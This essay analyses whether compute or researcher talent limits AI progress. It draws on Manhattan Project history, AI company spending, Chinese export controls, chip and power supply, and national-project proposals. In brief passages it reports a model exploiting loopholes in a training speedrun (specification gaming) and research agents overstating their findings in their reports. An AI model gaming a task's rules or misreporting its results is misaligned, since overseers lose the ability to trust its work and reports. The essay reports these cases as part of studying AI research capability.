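Experiments could matter a great deal, because they use the same chips as the AI researchers. Suppose that testing an idea takes one unit of compute to run the AI researcher and nine units for experiments. If the AI researcher needs only a tenth as much compute, each idea takes 9.1 units instead of 10, and a company can test only about 10% more ideas. But if better AI researchers take as much compute to run as before and design experiments that need half as much, the company can test about 80% more ideas. Whether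 compute and labour are complements or substitutes depends largely on how far careful thought can reduce the need for experiments.

Tadepalli's two returns are themselves uncertain. One of his four sources for efficiency is the part of Gundlach and colleagues' result that does not depend on scale, and using that source alone would lower the return from 1.07 to about 0.1. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result, so both models depend heavily on a number that researchers have not measured well.

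His estimate for capability comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, the share of research that only people can do would fall by about 92% in a year, or by about 69% without growth in compute. The estimate relies on length being what makes research tasks hard for AI, but some short decisions may require more judgement than a long programming job.

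### What research agents can do so far

AI agents are already very good at some research tasks with a clear score. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat the speed record for training a small image-recognition model on one chip, and it also exploited loopholes in the rules. In tests by the AI companies, models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours for such problems.

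AI agents have done much worse when they had to find a new method or decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. In the human method, an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. Their reports also overstated what they had found.

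In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, additional money for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the research.

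Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could see how much was left and had been told to use it. A larger budget for running them would therefore have made almost no difference. The agents lacked the judgement to recognise that their work was not good enough and to decide what to try next, which is closer to a shortage of talent than of compute.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. But the weaknesses appeared in more than one system. Kirgis and colleagues had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and when they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same problems. Companies have since released stronger models, so these mid-2026 results don't show what agents can do now.

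They still count against Tadepalli's high estimate for capability. If the remaining human tasks are hard because they require judgement, METR's measurements of task length may be of little use for predicting how soon AI will be able to do them. Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions made during research. One of its models made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

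#### The companies' own reports

Inside the companies, people work with agents and can supply the judgement that agents lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. But people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up as much as coding and experimentation had.

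OpenAI also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not mean research became three times as fast, because the figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a further OpenAI report, published in November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to inference. Some researchers spent as much as $23,000 a day on agents, which would come to almost $6 million over a year of 250 working days, so OpenAI evidently considers the extra labour very valuable for at least some of its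 staff.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that AI can yet improve itself without people. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated its new models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The same month, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Anthropic thinks full self-improvement has not happened but could come sooner than most institutions expect.

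According to The Decoder, Anthropic also said that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This could still be consistent with OpenAI's account of human control, because a small percentage of decisions can include the most important ones. For example, reorganising Los Alamos around implosion was a single decision.

For now, agents seem to replace engineering labour much better than the judgement of a good researcher. If so, they make that judgement more valuable and allow each researcher to test more ideas. Compute for experiments may then run short before agents can do a whole research project, because testing each extra idea requires chips and the agents use some of the same chips.

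Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure how far compute can replace researchers by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, although using AI labour would reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

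## What AI companies and countries run short of

No AI company has published the results of such an experiment, so outsiders must rely on indirect signs of what the companies lack. The four tests from growth diagnostics cover what buyers pay for an input, what happens when they get more of it, how they work around a shortage, and who succeeds with little of it. In one respect, these tests are easier to apply to AI than to a wartime programme, because AI companies hire researchers and buy chips at market prices. But the companies keep many of those prices secret, and American and Chinese companies face different shortages.

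### What researchers and chips cost

Most of the famous figures for researchers' pay are reported offers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had been offered that much, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). This was an actual payment, but it was not a salary, since it also covered a licence to technology from his start-up, Character.AI.

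Reported pay for AI researchers in China has risen at every level. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which draws on headhunters and unnamed employees, reports that ordinary researchers expected a little over 1 million yuan a year in 2025 and more than 2 million ($300,000) in 2026. A handful of people at each company reportedly earned more than 100 million yuan ($15 million).

Most confirmed figures are company-wide totals. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish theirs when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI compared those figures with press reports of Anthropic's finances.

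| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 70% | 57% | 62% |

All three companies spent more than twice as much on compute as on staff, but changes in price are better evidence of scarcity than total spending. Wallstreetcn's *硅谷AI现状* cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The price rose even though the H100 first shipped in 2022 and ageing chips normally get cheaper. At that rate it would roughly double in a year, much as ordinary researchers' pay did in China.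 These increases suggest that both compute and researchers were scarce, but they don't show which was scarcer.

High pay may itself result from large stocks of chips. At $2.35 an hour, an H100 costs about $20,600 a year, so a researcher on $15 million costs as much as 720 of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At a company that size, the researcher would only have to make the chips 0.04% more productive to cover the cost. A small company could not justify paying the same person that much.

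In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis's founder Dylan Patel said that compute cost $10–15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. If another megawatt would have earned anything like that, compute was worth several times its price to Anthropic. This is close to a measured shadow price, but for revenue instead of research progress. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic earned roughly $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million in May 2026, but these figures are less helpful because they are averages and don't measure what one more researcher would have added.

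### What followed when companies got more

Meta made the most visible attempt to buy talent quickly. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. That June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. It then recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals.

In October 2026, Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and claimed the best results so far on some tests of AI agents. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The score does not cover Muse Wonder Full.

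Sixteen months of expensive hiring had not put Meta in the lead. It might have been further behind without the new researchers, and a new team needs time to work well together. A shortage of chips may also have held Meta back, even though it is one of the world's largest buyers of them. Meta needs chips for its other products as well as for AI research, and Epoch AI thinks that its main AI laboratory probably did not have the most compute in 2025.

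Anthropic had the opposite problem, too little computing power. Epoch AI judges that it was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, partly by choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Demand then grew much faster than its supply of chips. In May Anthropic agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and raised customers' usage limits at the same time.

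The SpaceX chips let Anthropic serve more customers almost immediately. Their effect on research is harder to see, because Anthropic already had strong models before the deal. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, and most of that growth came before it had the chips.

SpaceX had built computing capacity for its own AI models, but it rented many of the chips to a competitor. That would have made little sense if chips were all it lacked. It may have been short of customers, good models or cash.

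### Getting around a shortage

Competitors now routinely supply each other with compute. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic's Amodei first asked Meta for compute, but Meta declined. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, the AI chips designed by its competitor Google. About $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments to future compute also involve TPUs.

Small companies have fewer ways to get computing power. Some cloud providers now want multi-year contracts with up to 30% paid in advance. In July, the start-up investor Y Combinator set up a cluster of chips for its own companies. San Francisco Compute, which rents out other people's spare capacity, has collected servers from old chicken sheds in rural America.

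Companies also make elaborate plans to cope with a shortage of talent. One headhunter told Wallstreetcn that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model from scratch. An employee at one large company described a plan to approach the ten most important people at a rival. If they refused to move, the company would help them find investors for a start-up, so that the rival would lose them anyway. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, protects itself by keeping two teams of similar ability in some core areas of research.

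Companies that recruit a rival's researchers are partly gaining knowledge that the rival used compute to acquire. A full-scale experiment with a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, and many experiments fail. A researcher who remembers which ones failed can save a new employer from repeating them. An experienced researcher can therefore replace some compute, although an inexperienced one mostly adds to the demand for it.

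#### Does talent follow compute?

Shazeer's departure suggests that it can. Clark and colleagues report that, less than two years after returning to Google, he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and that he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. They do not establish that this was his only reason. Google is also one of the companies with the most compute, so his team lost compute because Google gave another project priority, not because the company had little overall. Wallstreetcn writes that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes intervenes to move compute to projects he favours.

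Other researchers have moved to companies with less compute. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, where he could lead a team. Young Chinese researchers often prefer DeepSeek or Moonshot to larger companies because they can work on the core of a leading model sooner. These moves suggest that researchers want enough compute for their own ideas and a say in how to use it, and that the company's total compute may matter less to them.

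Compute also affects how much talent a company has, because people learn to train a model on 10,000 chips by doing it, and few companies have that many chips to spare. A company with little compute may therefore end up with fewer experienced researchers, even if nobody leaves.

### Chinese developers under export controls

Chinese developers provide the best test of whether AI companies can succeed with little compute. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. If compute alone determined progress, Chinese models should be falling far behind.

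DeepSeek became well known for needing fewer chips. It reported in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the original export controls. At $2 an hour, that would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

DeepSeek saved compute on V3 mainly by using a mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into many parts and sends each token, or piece of text, through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek also compressed the record of earlier text that the model keeps in memory, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

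A standard approximation shows how much a mixture of experts can save:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) applies it to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ calculations. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 33 times as many. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on, but if the amount was about the same as for LongCat, the training took only a little over twice as many calculations as LongCat's.

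American companies use mixtures of experts too, so the design doesn't by itself give China an advantage.

#### What DeepSeek's founder said

In July 2026, a transcript of a meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spread online. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports from minutes of the meeting that Liang blamed compute for every difference between China and the US, including the difference in talent. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them only two months old. Liang thought the company was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute.

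Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said DeepSeek suspended a second round of fundraising partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. This suggests the leak was at least partly genuine. However, Liang had a reason to emphasise the shortage, because he was raising money for an expansion that included more chips.

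His reported views on talent also seem to conflict. In the translation published by The Low Down, he says the shortage of AI talent is temporary and that training more people will end it within two or three years. Yet in Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), he says keeping his team together is the one interest he will not give up. Both could be true if new graduates can fill most jobs but cannot replace people who have already trained a leading model.

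Liang also said that DeepSeek needed more high-quality examples for the later stages of training, a shortage that neither money nor chips would quickly relieve. About half of its core researchers were labelling data, and he expected the work to take about another year.

#### How much of the gap skill has closed

DeepSeek's lag of 12 to 18 months is about what one would expect from a company with a twentieth of its rivals' compute and equally good methods. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and methods have become roughly three times as efficient each year, according to the estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' model. If the leaders' compute grows as fast as Anthropic's spending, the two gains together equal a 12-fold increase in compute each year. At that rate, a 20-fold increase takes about 1.2 years (12^1.2 ≈ 20),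 so a developer with equally good methods and a twentieth of the compute should be about 14 months behind.

A shorter lag would imply more efficient methods. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight (publicly downloadable) model on tests of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. A lag that short corresponds to a fourfold difference in compute. If Z.ai also had a twentieth of the leaders' compute, its methods would have to be about five times as efficient as theirs.

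Nobody has published that ratio for Z.ai, and one kind of test may not represent the rest. The calculation also assumes that the estimate of threefold progress in methods is right. The evidence so far suggests that Chinese developers have kept up with the best methods, which takes great skill, but it is less clear whether they have found better ones.

Some of the apparent efficiency may also come from distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of LongCat's training text. Good examples can improve a model far out of proportion to their number, especially late in training, but a company would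 not learn from them how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together.

#### Foreign chips and Huawei's

DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the software for Chinese chips, which has more bugs and worse documentation than Nvidia's.

The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of these chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million of its own. Nvidia's are much more powerful, so Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

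Huawei's AI chip output depends most on high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's likely production shows that China makes little of this memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type of memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
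| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei cannot legally replace. Half use slower memory, and Huawei designed them for the part of a model's work that slow memory affects least, just as Junkers designed its jet engine around a shortage of nickel. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Huawei will be limited less by memory and more by its weak processors, partly because its manufacturers cannot buy EUV machines.

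#### Whether the controls bind

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the controls are working. It estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It says Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That seems too pessimistic, because by Epoch AI's figures a 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output in 2026.

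Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the controls mainly raise costs and change how Chinese companies design their models. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, though the model performs below the leading ones. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s would need about five days. A delay of a month and a half is tolerable for one final training run, but much worse for a company that wants to test many ideas before that run.

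Money limits Chinese companies too. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even if it spent all its new funding on compute. Export controls make this worse by restricting access to Nvidia chips, which at Epoch AI's assumed prices provide about 3.4 times as much raw computing power per dollar as Huawei's.

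But more money alone would not solve the problem. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first round. At $20,000 each, that would pay for 370,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. The supply of chips therefore probably limits the leading Chinese developers. Their skill has kept them fairly close to the leaders, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes in December 2026. With more chips, they would very likely be closer.

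DeepSeek expects its chip shortage to ease somewhat. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Huawei might deliver chips suitable for training as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

### Chips, power and money

American companies can buy any chip they want, but they have to wait for it. Epoch AI found that in 2025 manufacturers could have made more processors than they could use. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, held up finished AI chips. By early 2026 that memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, compared with 52% two years earlier. The United States and China were therefore both short of high-bandwidth memory, although at very different levels of output.

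Finished chips also need a building with enough electricity. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists late permits and shortages of equipment and labour among the causes of data centre delays. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) counts sites that already have permits and a large power connection among the scarcest inputs. Anthropic is using five sites, totalling 1.4 gigawatts, from several developers, partly because no single developer could have prepared them all as quickly.

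Epoch AI thinks money is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading companies. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annual revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since provided nearly $50 billion for chips and data centres. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of these loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion, but wanted 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that lacked Broadcom's promise. Anthropic could evidently borrow on its own prospects, but it needed a richer company's backing to borrow so much so cheaply.

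The Information instead called capital the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies borrow money to buy chips that they rent out, so they would notice a shortage of capital first.

The limiting resource may differ between a single company and the whole industry. A single company can get more compute by outbidding others, since most AI compute is still outside the leading laboratories, as Epoch AI estimates. Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about a third of the new capacity in 2026. Once they have most of the capacity, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply, which has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

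Increasing the supply faster would take a huge amount of money. The industry already invests nearly $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI projected in June that investment by five of the largest American cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon alone reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion (Parekh, 2026, *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia*). Finance may therefore become the limit within a few years, even if chips and power are the limit now.

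### Where researchers can go

Both governments have also tried to influence where researchers work. In 2025 the news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. That October China introduced the K visa for young foreign science and technology graduates, who do not need an employer to sponsor them.

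The United States has made it harder for foreign researchers to come. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In September President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. A laboratory that pays a researcher millions of dollars a year can easily afford the fee. It is a much greater obstacle for a university or small company hiring someone at the start of a career, before anyone knows whether that person will become one of the few who can lead a large training run.

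## Arguments from the Manhattan Project to AI policy

American officials who want a bigger national effort in AI often cite the Manhattan Project as their model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a critique of such comparisons, reports that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which his department called AI "the next Manhattan Project". Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also made the comparison in a speech published by her office in *Slotkin Lays Out New Vision for American National Security*. She said the country had won its last such race by setting up the Manhattan Project and now needed the same ambition.

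People who cite the Manhattan Project disagree about why it worked, and their explanations lead to different policies. Some credit the enormous supply of industrial facilities and materials that the government provided. Others credit the scientists the country had trained or taken in.

### The case for chips and power

The best-known proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. It recommended that the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders for them ahead of others.

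Neither step would add researchers, unless the companies spent the contract money on hiring. The rating resembles the one Groves obtained in September 1942 but might achieve less. A priority rating decides who gets scarce goods first, without increasing the supply. Groves was competing with the makers of ships and tanks, whereas AI companies compete for chips mainly with each other.

In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Jake Kwon, an American general, and the researcher Benjamin Jensen say that AI relies on mathematics and model designs that people already know, so success should depend less on one breakthrough than on compute, energy, networks, reliable data and a trained workforce. They propose that army engineers and reservists help build and protect data centres and power plants.

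The Energy Department's main programme, the Genesis Mission, has a more modest aim than winning a race to AGI. It is mostly a plan to use AI for research. President Trump's order of November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order requires the department to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, and to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. NETL, one of the department's laboratories, says the aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

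The order also provides for fellowships and apprenticeships, so it is partly about talent. But much of it depends on money that Congress has yet to provide. Scientific American noted that the order set no budget and came during massive cuts to research grants.

A big national project could also be dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, but warns that if one state tried to dominate the world through superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), its rivals would sabotage the attempt, perhaps by attacking data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind an American race also make it dangerous, because if superintelligence would determine which state is most powerful, other states have a strong reason to stop the project.

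### How large a national project could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would start the project, pool private companies' chips, and spend a share of national income similar to that of earlier projects.

They began with the money. The Manhattan Project at its peak cost 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA at the peak of Apollo cost about 0.8%, or $244 billion, and Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at that level. (Ord puts the bomb's peak at only a two-thousandth of GDP. That seems too low, because $1.8 billion over three years was nearly 0.3% of the American economy of the time.)

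They then converted the money into chips and the chips into calculations:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹.

- The 0.8 is the share of the money that goes on hardware.
- The bracket adds up the three years, with each dollar buying 30% more computing power than the year before.
- An H100 chip performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second for each dollar it costs.
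- A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
- The chips achieve 0.4 of their theoretical speed, and 8-bit numbers double that speed.

The result is about 5,600 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would provide half as much.

As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales. They estimated that American owners would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results.

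They estimated that these chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could secure that much power because developers already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let officials put the project's orders first. They therefore expected chips to run short before power did.

The power estimate may be too low. At the rating of a current server, 27 million H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, which explains much of the difference between that figure and the estimate, but Berg and Ho also assume 40% utilisation. If they reduced the power in proportion, they reduced it too much, because a chip working at 40% of its theoretical speed still draws most of its full power. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned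 gas capacity.

The AI industry now invests nearly $1 trillion a year, about four times the sum that Berg and Ho assumed in their estimate, so extra money is no longer the main thing a government could add. A government could still pool the chips, which Berg and Ho calculated would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress in scale forward by about a year.

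The estimate leaves out some drawbacks of pooling. Many of the chips now serve paying customers, and others run experiments for competing research teams. A merged project might pursue fewer approaches than those teams do now. Extra chips would also not remove a delay that Berg and Ho acknowledge: developers have to carry out a series of test runs before a much larger one. They suggest this may be partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

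### The case for scientists

Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, think such plans misread the history. They attribute the bomb to decades of scientific development rather than three frantic years. They say the United States succeeded because it funded basic science, shared research with close allies and attracted physicists escaping the Nazis. They argue that China is now applying this lesson to AI through talent and steady research funding, while the United States risks forgetting it. According to the interview summary *Jack Burnham, Manhattan Project Lessons for AI and US-China Talent Competition* (2025), the United States continued to prioritize basic science after the war.

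The point about the refugees is right, since they included Bethe, Fermi, Szilard, Teller and Wigner. But they came because Germany and its allies drove them out, and while a government can avoid making that mistake, it can't plan on a rival making it. The point about government funding is weaker, because large-scale federal support for university science came mostly after the bomb. In an October 2026 Financial Times column, the historian Adam Tooze writes that the Manhattan Project itself began the era of such support.

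Recruiting scientists also takes years to produce results. Physicists who left Germany in 1933 had years to settle into their new posts before the bomb project needed them. The argument is therefore stronger for predicting who will lead in AI in the 2030s than who will lead next year, when Chinese developers will probably still be short of chips. The United States also started from a strong position. Before the visa restrictions of 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that more than 85% of Chinese PhD students in the country intended to stay.

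The table shows what each explanation implies for policy, but actual proposals mix the two. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, want both domestic chip factories and easier immigration for AI scientists.

| | If physical resources set the pace | If talent sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Admit people who can build and run plants | Recruit researchers and let foreign students stay |
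| Research funding | Long contracts with AI and data centre companies | Steady grants for basic science |
| Chips | Priority ratings, domestic factories, export controls | Enough for universities and new researchers to learn on |
| Power | New plants, quicker permits, help from the army | Enough to keep experiments running |

### How far the comparison holds

#### The finish line

The physicists at the first bomb test knew at once that they had succeeded, but Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (c. 2019) that researchers do not agree on how to recognise general AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to innovate and others to bring AI into the economy and into national security. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, also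 criticises the idea of a single finish line.

Once the Manhattan Project had enough uranium for its first bomb, more uranium would not have made that bomb ready sooner. AI has no such threshold, so extra chips and extra ideas both keep some value. Talent probably matters more for inventing new methods, while spreading AI through an economy takes more chips, power and ordinary skilled labour.

#### Reusable chips

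A bomb uses up its fissile material, but a training run leaves the chips intact. If a chip lasts four years, a 100-day run uses about 7% of its life. The owner can then use it for experiments, serve customers with it or rent it to a competitor. A company short of compute can therefore sometimes get more within weeks, whereas nobody could have obtained more uranium-235 that quickly.

This makes a shortage of resources easier to relieve and raises the value of people who choose well between uses for them. But the same chips can also run AI research agents, and if those agents acquire good judgement, compute will start to replace the talent that directs it.

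A government can stockpile uranium for decades, but a stockpile of chips soon loses much of its value because chips go out of date. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, new chips give almost three times as much computing power for the same money after four years.

#### Copies

A second bomb needed as much uranium as the first, whereas anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. Gibbons cites two experts who say nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing such a powerful and adaptable tool to the public. Model files could also be stolen. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal groups.

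The documents Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union spared its bomb designers some work, but the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model would avoid both the research and the computing needed to train it, but would still need chips to run it for many users and skilled people to build a better one. Copying therefore makes a lead in talent less valuable and the number of chips available to run models more important.

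Ideas may spread almost as easily. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Ord's view that key ideas in AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, so rival teams would stay close behind.

#### Who supplies the material

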